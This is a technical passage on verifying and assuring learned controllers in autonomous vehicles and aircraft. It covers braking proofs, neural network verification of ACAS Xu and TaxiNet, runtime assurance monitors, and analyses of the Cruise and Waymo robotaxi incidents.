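$$\lambda = \sum_i r_i P_i$$

Multiplying the rate per mile by the average speed gives the rate per hour. The table shows this calculation for the original braking model, using an average speed of 25 mph over the whole journey.

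| How often the car meets an obstacle | Collisions per 100 million miles | Average driving time between collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Every mile | 29 | 140,000 hours |
| Every 10 miles | 2.9 | 1.4 million hours |
| Every 100 miles | 0.29 | 14 million hours |
| Every 1,000 miles | 0.03 | 140 million hours |

The *exposure* figure $r_i$ is often the least reliable number in the calculation. An error in it carries directly into the result, and more simulation cannot reduce it. Police reports record crashes but not normal stops behind a parked van, so the team has to count such encounters in driving logs. It also has to decide which approaches to count. A car that has already slowed to 10 m/s for a queue is not in the situation the model describes, and including those approaches would make $r_i$ too high.

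Estimating a frequency by counting encounters has the same statistical limits as crash testing. An estimate based on 100 recorded encounters has a standard error of about 10 per cent. A team can record 100 encounters with ordinary obstacles in a few weeks of driving, but it would have to record 10 million encounters to find 100 examples of an obstacle class that appears once in 100,000. Rare conditions often cause most of the risk, and their frequency is the hardest to measure.

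Exposure also changes with the place, the season and the car's own behaviour. Liu and colleagues give the example of a car that stays out of other drivers' blind spots, so fewer of them cut in front of it. Logs from human drivers would overstate how often this car faces a cut-in, and understate it for a car that lingers in blind spots. Liu and colleagues simulate whole trips, which lets the car's behaviour determine its exposure, but the result then depends on how realistically the simulated drivers create those encounters. A team that uses separate figures for failure probability and exposure should report both, with a range for each, so that an operator in another city can replace the exposure with a local count.

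## Proving that a class of failures cannot occur

An estimated crash rate can miss failures that were never sampled. A proof covers every case the model allows, including those nobody has simulated, but it requires firm limits on what can happen and is valid only while those limits hold.

### A proof for the braking car

Suppose the detector always reports the obstacle while the car is at least 40 metres away, and the delay before braking never exceeds 0.7 seconds. At 20 m/s, with braking of 8 m/s², the stopping distance is at most

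$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le 20 \times 0.7 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 8} = 14 + 25 = 39 \text{ m}$$

The car therefore stops with at least a metre to spare. One calculation is enough for infinitely many combinations of distance and delay, because an earlier report or a shorter delay can only leave more room. The proof assumes that:

- the car is going no faster than 20 m/s when the detector reports, and does not speed up during the delay;
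- the brakes deliver at least 8 m/s² as soon as the delay ends, and keep doing so until the car stops;
- the obstacle does not move towards the car;
- the car keeps braking even if the detector loses the obstacle;
- no fault breaks any of these limits.

The proof uses no probabilities. At 20.5 m/s the car could need 40.6 metres to stop, so the proof would no longer apply, although nearly every approach would still end safely. The proof's weak point is its condition on the detector, which fails about once in 32,000 approaches on the fitted curve.

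This proof is easy because the controller follows a one-line rule. If a neural network set the braking force, an engineer would first have to determine every command it could output.

### Bounding the outputs of a network

Many networks are built from *ReLU* units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Take a tiny network with one input $x$ and the output

$$y = \max(0,\, x-1) - \max(0,\, x-2)$$

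An engineer wants to prove that $y$ is never negative when $x$ is between 1 and 3. The quickest method bounds each unit separately. The first unit's output is between 0 and 2 and the second's is between 0 and 1, so $y$ is between −1 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose, because they allow the first unit to be at its lowest while the second is at its highest, which no single $x$ can produce.

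Splitting the problem into two cases at $x = 2$ fixes this. Below $x = 2$ the second unit is off, so $y = x - 1$, which runs from 0 to 1. Above $x = 2$ both units are on, so $y = (x-1) - (x-2) = 1$. The output is always between 0 and 1, so the property holds.

Verification tools do the same on a much larger scale, bounding what they can and splitting into cases where the bounds are too loose. Each ReLU unit may double the number of cases, so 300 units could in principle produce $2^{300}$. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, note that checking even simple properties of networks is NP-complete, so the work can grow very quickly with network size. Good tools avoid most of the splits, but how many they avoid depends on the network and the property being checked.

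### One step of a reachable set

Knowing the network's commands solves only part of the problem, because each command moves the car and changes the network's next input. Reachability tools track a whole set of states through this feedback loop.

Suppose the brakes have just come on. The car is 26 to 28 metres from the obstacle, its speed is 19 to 20 m/s, and the braking can be anything from 8 to 9 m/s². After half a second:

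- the highest speed is $20 - 8 \times 0.5 = 16$ m/s, and the lowest is $19 - 9 \times 0.5 = 14.5$ m/s;
- the shortest distance is $26 - 20 \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 8 \times 0.5^2 = 17$ metres;
- the longest distance is $28 - 19 \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 9 \times 0.5^2 \approx 19.6$ metres.

The new set is a box of distances from 17 to 19.6 metres and speeds from 14.5 to 16 m/s. Repeating the step brings the shortest distance down to 10, 5, 2 and finally 1 metre, by which time even the fastest car has stopped. None of the boxes contains a collision, so no car that started in the first box can crash.

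The box also contains states that no car can reach, such as being 17 metres away at 14.5 m/s. A car at that speed must have started at 19 m/s and braked at 9 m/s², so it would be at least 17.6 metres away. Such extra states do not invalidate a proof of safety, because the set still contains everything that can happen. But the next step starts from them as well. If they accumulate, the set may grow until it touches the obstacle even though no real car would, and the tool then cannot prove that the car is safe.

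When a network issues the commands, the tool first bounds them over the whole box and then uses those bounds in place of "8 to 9 m/s²". Looser bounds therefore make the set grow faster.

### Guarantees without a time limit

Reachability usually covers a fixed number of seconds. A *barrier function* can cover all future time without calculating any steps. It gives each state a number that is negative at the start, is zero or more in every unsafe state, and never increases as the system moves. For the braking car with $d$ metres left, one such function is

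$$B = \frac{v^2}{16} - d$$

which is the distance the car needs minus the distance it has. If it brakes at some rate $a$ of 8 m/s² or more, then

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -\frac{va}{8} + v = v\left(1 - \frac{a}{8}\right) \le 0$$

When the brakes come on, the car has at least 26 metres left and needs 25 to stop, so $B$ is −1 or less. A collision would require $d = 0$ and hence $B \ge 0$. Since $B$ cannot rise, the car cannot collide, however the braking varies above 8 m/s².

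Finding the function is the hard part. Researchers have trained networks to propose one and then tried to verify it, but Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) report in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that for continuous time this approach had not scaled beyond simple linear control functions.

Theorem provers handle systems that mix computer decisions with continuous motion, known as *hybrid systems*. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, work through a car that approaches an obstacle and may choose, at intervals no longer than $T$, either to brake or to accelerate. An unknown disturbance changes its acceleration by up to $d_{\max}$. The car must always keep a gap larger than

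$$\frac{v^2}{2(b - d_{\max})}$$

and it may accelerate only if the gap would still be large enough after time $T$. At 20 m/s, a disturbance of 1 m/s² raises the braking distance from 25 metres to 28.6. The proof works by induction. The gap is sufficient at the start, and one round of deciding and driving keeps it sufficient, so it stays sufficient after any number of rounds. A program called KeYmaera X checks the reasoning, but no algorithm can find every such proof automatically, and people have to supply some of the ideas. Fulton and Platzer refuse to leave out disturbances that have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring, because on a long drive one of them may well occur.

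The proof doesn't depend on why the car brakes or accelerates, so its guarantee holds for any controller that stays within the rules, including a learned one.

### The advice of ACAS X

Aircraft collision avoidance is the best test of these methods so far, because several groups have applied them to versions of the same system. That system, ACAS X, was simulated in the earlier stress tests and looks up its advice in a large table of scores. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) investigates where that advice is safe.

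The table defines about 29 million regions in five dimensions, far too many for a theorem prover to handle directly. For each kind of advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", Jeannin and colleagues instead derived a formula for the positions from which a pilot who obeys the advice cannot come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the other aircraft. They proved the formulas correct in KeYmaera X, allowing for a delayed response and for any climb that satisfies the advice. They then compared the formulas with the table at all 648 billion combinations of values it stores, which took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

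In one case, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. A second aircraft, 600 feet above it, is descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and the two will meet in 20 seconds. If both carry on, the first will be 560 feet above the second when they meet. The table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who levelled off at once would gain only about 70 feet more, and the second aircraft would descend to within about 30 feet of the first one's height. Following the advice would cause a near collision unless ACAS X changed it in time.

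Among the 196 billion states in which no advice was already in force, ACAS X gave advice that failed the formula in about 15 billion where other advice would have passed. Most of these are not faults. ACAS X often begins with mild advice and strengthens it later, to avoid alarming pilots unnecessarily, but the first formulas assumed that the pilot would follow the same advice indefinitely. Jeannin and colleagues then derived a second set of formulas that allow for one later correction. Over the whole table, between 32 million and 899 million states still failed, depending on the assumed delay and acceleration, or at most 0.14 per cent of the total. Some of those may be harmless too, because satisfying the formulas is sufficient for safety but not necessary.

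The ACAS X team independently found the "do not climb" problem through simulation and set out to fix it in a later version. Jeannin and colleagues gave the team encounters based on the other failures to use in stress tests.

The proof covers the formulas but not the table. ACAS X interpolates between the table's stored values, and the comparison checked only those values. Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test, not a verification. The model is also limited to one intruder with a constant vertical speed, and both aircraft fly straight when seen from above. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) point out that existing analyses severely limited the intruder's manoeuvres, and that this weakens their guarantees in real airspace. Their paper, *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, addresses this restriction.

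### Forty-five networks and an unsafe loop

ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, and it tells them to turn rather than climb. Its lookup table needed more than 2 gigabytes, which worried engineers who had to fit it into certified avionics. Researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units, and it scores five commands: weak left, strong left, weak right, strong right, and "clear of conflict" (do nothing).

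*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that could check such networks for every input in a range. The table gives some of its results.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41; ran out of time on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the command is never "clear of conflict" (first of two versions) | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
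| With a near intruder approaching from the left, the command is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the command is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | – |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the command is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violation found | 11 hours |

The violation matched a discrepancy seen in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property failed for 35 networks, but their behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so the specification was at fault. The solver used floating-point arithmetic for speed. *Reluplex* describes safeguards against rounding errors but does not claim that they rule out a wrong answer.

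All of these properties concern a single command. A proof that the aircraft will turn when an intruder is straight ahead does not show that it will turn early enough, or that the next command won't turn it back. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) combined bounds on the networks' outputs with limits on how aircraft move to check whole encounters. Some networks inspired by ACAS X passed this check, but potentially unsafe encounters appeared when the limits on motion were relaxed.

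Bak and Tran (2022) then examined the loop with the original 45 networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They found the system unsafe even though they made its task as easy as they could, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed every command at once, and an intruder that flew in a straight line at constant speed.

The researchers worked backwards from all the possible near collisions, which they divided into 1.27 million groups by the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings. For each group, a program calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and ran the networks there to check whether they would have given the command that led to the near collision. If so, the program went back another second. If this chain reached a point where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, an encounter could start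 normally and end in a near collision. To keep the number of cases finite, the program rounded each state to the nearest point on a grid before running the networks.

It found such a chain within a minute. Rounding might have caused the failure, so Bak and Tran replayed it on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still came too close. In one encounter, a slow aircraft turns as soon as the intruder comes into range but can't get out of the way. In another, the aircraft is already moving clear when the system turns it back into the intruder's path. The second is the more serious fault, because in the first, a slow aircraft might be unable to escape a much faster one under any controller.

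Bak and Tran also proved that the rounded system is safe in all 3.7 million cases for aircraft flying at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found another near collision. The proof covers the system only with its rounding step, so an engineer who wanted to rely on it would have to build the rounding into the aircraft. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second.

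Simulation would have found some of the failures. Bak and Tran simulated random encounters in batches of 1.5 million. When the height difference was constant, an average of 17 encounters per batch ended in a near collision, nearly all of them with a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When the height difference was shrinking, only about one batch in 14 produced a near collision. In every near collision that random simulation found, the aircraft carrying the system was flying at 452 feet per second or less, whereas the backward search had found one at 964 feet per second.

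The prototype was therefore unsafe even though all 42 networks that *Reluplex* tested on the "directly ahead" properties had passed. Checks on a single network can still be useful, but somebody has to choose the property by reasoning about the loop. Teuber and colleagues start with a theorem-proving result like the one for the car and derive from it exactly which commands are safe in each state. Then they check that the network always gives one of those commands. If it does, the guarantee also covers the loop with the network in it, with no time limit. On a benchmark for vertical collision avoidance, they proved some scenarios safe and, in others, listed every region where the network's commands were unsafe. The approach requires a proved set of safe commands, which nobody has for many tasks.

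### Proofs about TaxiNet

ACAS Xu takes five numbers as input, but TaxiNet, the network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, takes a camera image. Any proof about TaxiNet's control loop therefore needs one of the models described earlier, either of the camera or of the network's errors.

With the error table, *probabilistic model checking* calculates the exact probability of failure in the model without sampling any runs. A simplified version fits on paper. Suppose the aircraft has three headings (straight, left and right) and turns one notch away from whatever heading TaxiNet reports. If it is already pointing right and turns further right, it has failed, and the same applies on the left. The measured error rates give these probabilities for each step:

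| Heading now | Straight next | Left next | Right next | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 2.1% | 30.4% | 0% |
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Right | 51.6% | 0% | 37.7% | 10.7% |

An aircraft that starts straight cannot fail in the first step. Its chance of failing in the second is 30.4 per cent of 10.7 per cent, or about 3.3 per cent. Repeating the multiplication through the table gives a total chance of failure of 13 per cent after five steps and 28 per cent after ten. These figures show how quickly modest perception errors add up in a control loop. They are not estimates for the real aircraft, because the steering in this example is far cruder than TaxiNet's. Programs such as PRISM and Storm do the same calculation for models with very many states.

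The calculation also shows which errors matter. The error with the highest rate, reporting "straight" when the aircraft points right, causes no failure by itself. Reporting "left" when the aircraft points right is dangerous because the correction then goes the wrong way. Mitra and colleagues describe a method that automatically finds the conditions needed for safety. It removes the camera and the network from the model, allows any reported position, and finds the weakest condition on the reports that would still keep the aircraft on the taxiway. In the simplified version, the condition is that TaxiNet never confuses left with right. About 211 of the 1,972 test images with a right heading violate it, so this network cannot be proved safe. A better-trained network might satisfy the condition on every test image, but that would still not prove that it does so on all images.

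Joining the image generator to TaxiNet as a single network allows proofs that cover every image the generator can produce. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark built from this network in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The network has about 203,000 parameters. The task is to prove that, in each region, its steering stays within a fixed margin of a simple linear formula. If it does, an engineer can replace the network with the formulas and the margin, and analyse the loop with ordinary control-system tools.

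### What the tools can handle

VNN-COMP is a yearly contest for tools that check a network alone. In 2025, seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems. A tool scored 10 points for a correct proof or a genuine counterexample and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The problems still include the ACAS Xu networks, which have 13,000 parameters each, but they extend to an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. Some of the questions about that classifier allow only a single pixel to change.

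The size of the largest network is therefore a poor guide to what the tools can prove, because the difficulty depends at least as much on how many inputs may vary, and how far. Another problem set uses two vision transformers, the type of network behind many recent image models. Its designers cut them down to two and three layers to make verification feasible. The tools must determine whether the answer can change when each pixel may vary by 1/255 of its range. These two networks classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly, so a tool may well prove that a wrong answer is stable.

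Not every reported success is a proof. SobolBox, one of the seven tools, samples inputs and reports a property as true when the sampling gives confidence that the extremes have been found. Its developer describes this method as unsound. Another tool, NNV, includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Anyone using a result in a safety argument therefore has to check which method produced it.

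Closed-loop problems are much smaller. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools worked on 12 systems. One tool, CORA, proved 14 of 23 cases safe or successful, found violations in seven and could not decide two. The table gives a few of its results.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers of the controller | Time covered | Result | Computing time |
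|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | Proved | 33 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | Proved | 412 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, training for robustness | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | Proved | 2 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | Undecided | 95 s |

In the docking case, the simulated runs looked stable, but the reachable set grew until it was useless. The robot's two controllers are the same size, but one was about 180 times faster to verify because it was trained on whole sets of states rather than single points. Developers who intend to prove something about a network should therefore plan for the proof before training.

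The range of starting conditions is also narrow. In the problem closest to the braking example, a car follows another that suddenly slows down. CORA proved in 3 seconds that the gap stays safe, but only for 5 seconds of driving, with the following car's initial speed confined to a 0.2 m/s range. Covering a motorway's range of speeds in slices of that size would take well over a hundred such proofs for this one manoeuvre, and more to vary the speed of the car in front.

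CORA checked a version of ACAS X in which nine small networks give vertical advice. It proved that the aircraft stays clear for the next ten seconds when its initial vertical speed is −19.5 feet per second. When the initial speed was −22.5 feet per second and the pilot always chose the least helpful of the permitted accelerations, CORA took less than a tenth of a second to find a near collision.

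None of these controllers takes camera images as input. A tool can prove useful facts about a small controller that receives a few reliable numbers, but we still have to assume that the learned perception system supplying those numbers is accurate.

### From aircraft to general AI

Some researchers want to apply the same scheme to AI systems that could act almost anywhere. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose that a powerful AI should come with a *world model*, which describes mathematically how its actions affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the model. The proof may put a limit on a probability, such as the chance of serious harm. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded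 AI, to develop this approach under Dalrymple's direction. Its intended first uses were bounded engineering problems such as running an electricity grid.

The main objection is that no adequate world model exists. The braking proof needs five assumptions about one car and one obstacle. An AI that writes software, gives advice and negotiates with people can cause harm in ways that nobody can list, and no equation predicts what a reader will do after reading a paragraph. The proposal's supporters know this problem well. Sanjit Seshia, who co-wrote the proposal, doubted in an earlier paper that anyone could name all the variables in rush-hour traffic.

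They reply that a world model needs to describe only what matters for the specification. It can specify a range for a quantity instead of an exact value, just as the braking proof allows any delay up to 0.7 seconds. Developers can also restrict the AI to a task that engineers already know how to model, and have it hand over to a simpler system when events depart from the model. AI could help write the models and find the proofs, and a small, trusted program could check the result.

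That reply works well for an electricity grid, where the physics is known and the operator can measure whether the model fits. It is much weaker for an AI that talks to the public. Wide limits on what people might do would make almost any output potentially harmful, so the verifier would reject almost everything. Finding proofs faster would not help, because the missing part is knowledge about the world. Even for ACAS X, which deals with aircraft whose motion engineers have measured over millions of flight hours, the early proofs had to assume that the intruder aircraft flies straight.

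## Limiting the controller and checking the model's assumptions in operation

Nobody can yet prove much about a large network that drives from camera images. Engineers can still use *runtime assurance*, in which a small, verified program takes over when the network is about to drive the vehicle out of the region where they know how to keep it safe. The proof then covers the small program instead of the network, but it depends on assumptions about brakes, sensors and people, which the operator has to keep checking while the system runs.

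### A simple controller behind a complex one

The best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally controls the vehicle, and a backup controller simple enough to verify can take over. A monitor tracks the vehicle's state and triggers the switch to the backup when necessary. Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example because it backs up its newer control laws with a second set based on those of the older 747.

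The switch must act before the danger is obvious, because the backup needs enough room to avoid it. A state is *recoverable* if the backup could take over there and keep the vehicle safe from then on. If the braking car's backup just applies the brakes, the car is in a recoverable state as long as its distance $d$ from the obstacle is more than its stopping distance, $v\tau + v^2/2b$.

The monitor checks the car every $T$ seconds. Between checks the network can do anything, and the worst it can do is accelerate at the car's maximum rate $a$. By the next check, the car may be travelling at $v + aT$ and have covered $vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2$. The monitor therefore leaves the network in charge only if

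$$d > vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + (v + aT)\tau + \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2b}$$

At 20 m/s, with ten checks a second and a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s², the switching distance is 37.9 metres. This is 2.9 metres more than the stopping distance, which leaves room for the network to stay in control until the next check.

The proof is an induction, like the earlier one for a car that may brake or accelerate. The car starts in a recoverable state, and each successful check guarantees that the car will still be in a recoverable state at the next check, whatever the network does. So when a check fails, the backup still has room to stop the car. Engineers can retrain or replace the network without redoing the proof. But they have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, and make sure that a frozen network can't block them, for example by running them on a separate processor.

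The standards body ASTM International wrote this design into F3269, a standard practice published for drones in 2017 and extended to other aircraft in 2021. F3269 surrounds a complex function with a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions and checks on the incoming data. Developers apply conventional assurance to these protective parts, but they still have to work out the switching condition for their own aircraft.

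The most successful example in flight, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, protects aircraft from a pilot's mistakes. US Air Force F-16s have carried it since 2014. The system repeatedly predicts the path of an escape manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls level and pulls up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the escape is about to become impossible, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. On a training flight over Arizona in 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft dived at supersonic speed until the system pulled it out. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

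A human pilot is at least as hard to verify as a neural network, so this is good evidence for the architecture. But avoiding hills is easier than avoiding other cars in traffic, because hills don't move and the system can find them on a map instead of having to recognise them.

### Needless stops, shared blindness and nowhere to go

A cautious monitor interrupts manoeuvres that were going well. Suppose the braking car detects a parked van at 60 metres and plans a smooth stop 1 metre behind it, slowing at about 4 m/s². When it has slowed to 9 m/s, it is about 11 metres from the van. The formula requires slightly more distance because it allows for a burst of acceleration and another half-second delay, so the backup brakes hard unnecessarily. A smooth stop planned to end 2 metres behind the van would narrowly pass every check. Engineers could relax the rule by letting the monitor account for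 brakes that are already on, but they would then have to verify a more complicated monitor.

Hard braking can also cause a rear-end crash. The designers of the F-16 system put avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way ahead of preventing collisions, so the system waits until very late to intervene.

The monitor also needs the distance to the obstacle. If it gets that distance from the same learned detector as the network, it will prevent none of the collisions in the original braking model. Those collisions all happen because the detector reports the obstacle too late, and until then the obstacle is missing from the monitor's data too. The backup helps only when the detector has found the obstacle and the network responds badly. Protecting against late detection requires a second source of information that fails for different reasons, such as radar.

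Some situations have no safe fallback. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car that stops in a tunnel or on a level crossing may be in more danger than one that keeps going. The car industry calls the state a vehicle falls back to a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that this means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the risk need not be minimal. The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the definition to include a minimum standard. He says a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not, arguably should not be called Level 4, the industry's label for vehicles that need no human to take over.

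If no recoverable state exists on some road, the controller has to stay off that road. Waymo did this during two recalls in 2026. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo's software could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service while it worked on a permanent fix. NHTSA's notice for the other recall says Waymo restricted freeway driving after its cars entered closed construction zones at speed. These restrictions reduce service for passengers, but they take effect before a full fix is ready.

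### Counting late sightings

The proof for the braking car assumed that the detector always reports the obstacle at 40 metres or more. A report at 38 metres breaks that assumption, but the car can still stop if its delay is the usual half second. The probability of a late report on the fitted curve is $\Phi(-4) \approx 3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ per encounter.

Late reports are about 110 times as common as collisions, so a team can measure their rate much sooner. By the failure-free formula, about 95,000 encounters without a late report show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. Showing the collision rate directly takes about 10 million encounters without a collision. For a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and meets an obstacle every ten miles, this is the difference between two days and six months. (A detector that only just met the limit would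 usually fail this test, so the team needs a better detector or a longer count.)

This gain depends heavily on the fitted curve. Without the curve, 95,000 clean encounters show only that the car crashes at most once in about 32,000 approaches. The other factor of 110 comes from assuming that very few late reports are late enough to cause a crash, which can't be checked from a record without late reports.

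With glare on one approach in a thousand, as in the earlier example, the ratio of late reports to collisions falls to about eight to one. Counting late reports would still expose the problem. The team would get one about once in 5,300 approaches, six times as often as the model predicts, and would probably see several before the first crash.

The count also depends on noticing every late report. The car can't identify a delay as it happens, but once the detector reports an obstacle, a program can use the stored sensor data to work out when the obstacle first came into view. If the detector never reports an obstacle, the program has no report to start from, so the team also needs a second sensor or people who review a sample of ordinary drives.

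Sighting distance is only one of the model's assumptions. The leaking brakes described earlier could cause a crash even after a timely sighting at 55 metres, so the brakes need their own monitor, as do the speed and the delay. Some of these monitors allow an immediate response. If a sensor detects water on the road, the car can slow to 16 m/s, and it will then stop within 35 metres even if it brakes at only 5 m/s². A late sighting, however, is discovered after the encounter is over, so it can only be used to correct the model for the next car.

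### What to repeat after a change

Engineers can limit the work that follows an update by stating what each part of the system needs from the others, which Peper and colleagues describe as *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Each component has assumptions about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs, and two components are compatible if the first's guarantees satisfy the second's assumptions. For example, the detector guarantees a report by 40 metres, and the braking proof assumes one. If the team replaces the detector, it has to establish that guarantee again but does not have to redo the braking proof.

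| Change | Evidence that still holds | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger brakes | Sighting records | Braking tests, switching distance, collision rate |
| Retrained detector | Braking tests, proof of the backup | Sighting distances, search for failures, count of late reports from zero |
| New prediction or planning software | Sighting records, braking tests, proof of the backup | Closed-loop tests of every function that uses the new output, even if its own code is unchanged |
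| Wider ODD, such as night driving | Braking tests on the same road surfaces | Hazard list, sighting distances at night, encounter frequencies, checks of the simulator in the dark |
| New monitor or backup | Sighting records | Switching proof, tests of needless interventions |

The evidence in the middle column holds only if the change is confined to one part. For instance, a retrained detector that uses more computing time may also lengthen the delay before braking.

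It is hard to decide how much of a developer's record in other cities applies to a new one. Jang gives every software version, every city and every combination of the two its own effect on the crash rate, since software that learned mostly from Phoenix streets may do worse at San Francisco's dense intersections. The model also shares more evidence between similar places, since downtown Phoenix has more in common with downtown Austin than with its own suburbs. Sharing evidence between cities predicted crashes far better than treating each city separately, but Jang calculates that the benefit of the learned similarity measure would become detectable only with about twelve cities. Until data from that many cities are available, a claim that a new city resembles an old one rests mostly on judgment, so a developer should start there with few cars and tight limits.

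Engineers then use field data to update the model. Once they have traced a late report to glare, for example, they add glare to the model, repeat the search for failures and recalculate the collision rate. Three robotaxi incidents show how this works when something the model left out happens on a public road.

### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Koopman reconstructs the rest from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

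The fallback was to pull over, which is a sensible response to many collisions if the software correctly identifies what the car has hit. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between pulling over and staying put according to the type of collision, and misclassified this one as a side impact. That classification depended on tracking the pedestrian just before the impact, when the car's own body largely hid her from its lidar, so the fallback relied on the same perception system that had already lost track of her. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the software also misjudged the car's position. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software never identified them.

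The model of other road users also had a gap. Almost five seconds before the impact, the car's predictions for the pedestrian and the other vehicle were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not account for that possibility. When she entered its lane, the car had 0.78 seconds left. Braking at once would have avoided her completely. The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so under ISO 21448 these gaps were insufficiencies.

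Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, while it was still pulling over, so people discovered the problem as it happened. Cruise then spent about three weeks searching its driving records and simulating similar collisions. It concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, a fleet would have to drive 30 million miles without such a collision to rule the problem out from driving records alone. An analyst might have thought of a person under the car without any driving data, by asking when a command to pull over could be dangerous.

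California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges that this was partly because the regulator said the company had failed to disclose the dragging. Two days later Cruise halted its driverless fleet. It then recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said the updated version would have kept the car stationary. The recall covered only the response after a collision, not the lost tracking or the late braking. Koopman argues that a car that has probably just hit a pedestrian should not move again without at least approval from its remote staff.

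### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop for such buses, then drove on. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long contained a function that moves the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus, and the old function made it drive on.

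The failed assumption was that the old function would stay harmless when its inputs changed. A closed-loop test with a stopped school bus might have shown the fault if it had required the car to stay stopped until the stop arm retracted. Testing the old function with the previous predictions could not have shown it, nor could checking the new predictions alone.

Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. NHTSA opened an investigation that month, reasoning that a fleet driving two million miles a week had very probably done the same thing before. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo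 agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its fixes were sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

The violations continued, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one in Austin. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up pupils. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software fix could not have prevented this, because the assumption that failed was that the assistant would answer correctly. Boeing's system had similarly depended on pilots responding correctly. Waymo could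 require the car to wait whenever its own sensors suggest an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant says, though cars would then sometimes wait a long time behind parked buses.

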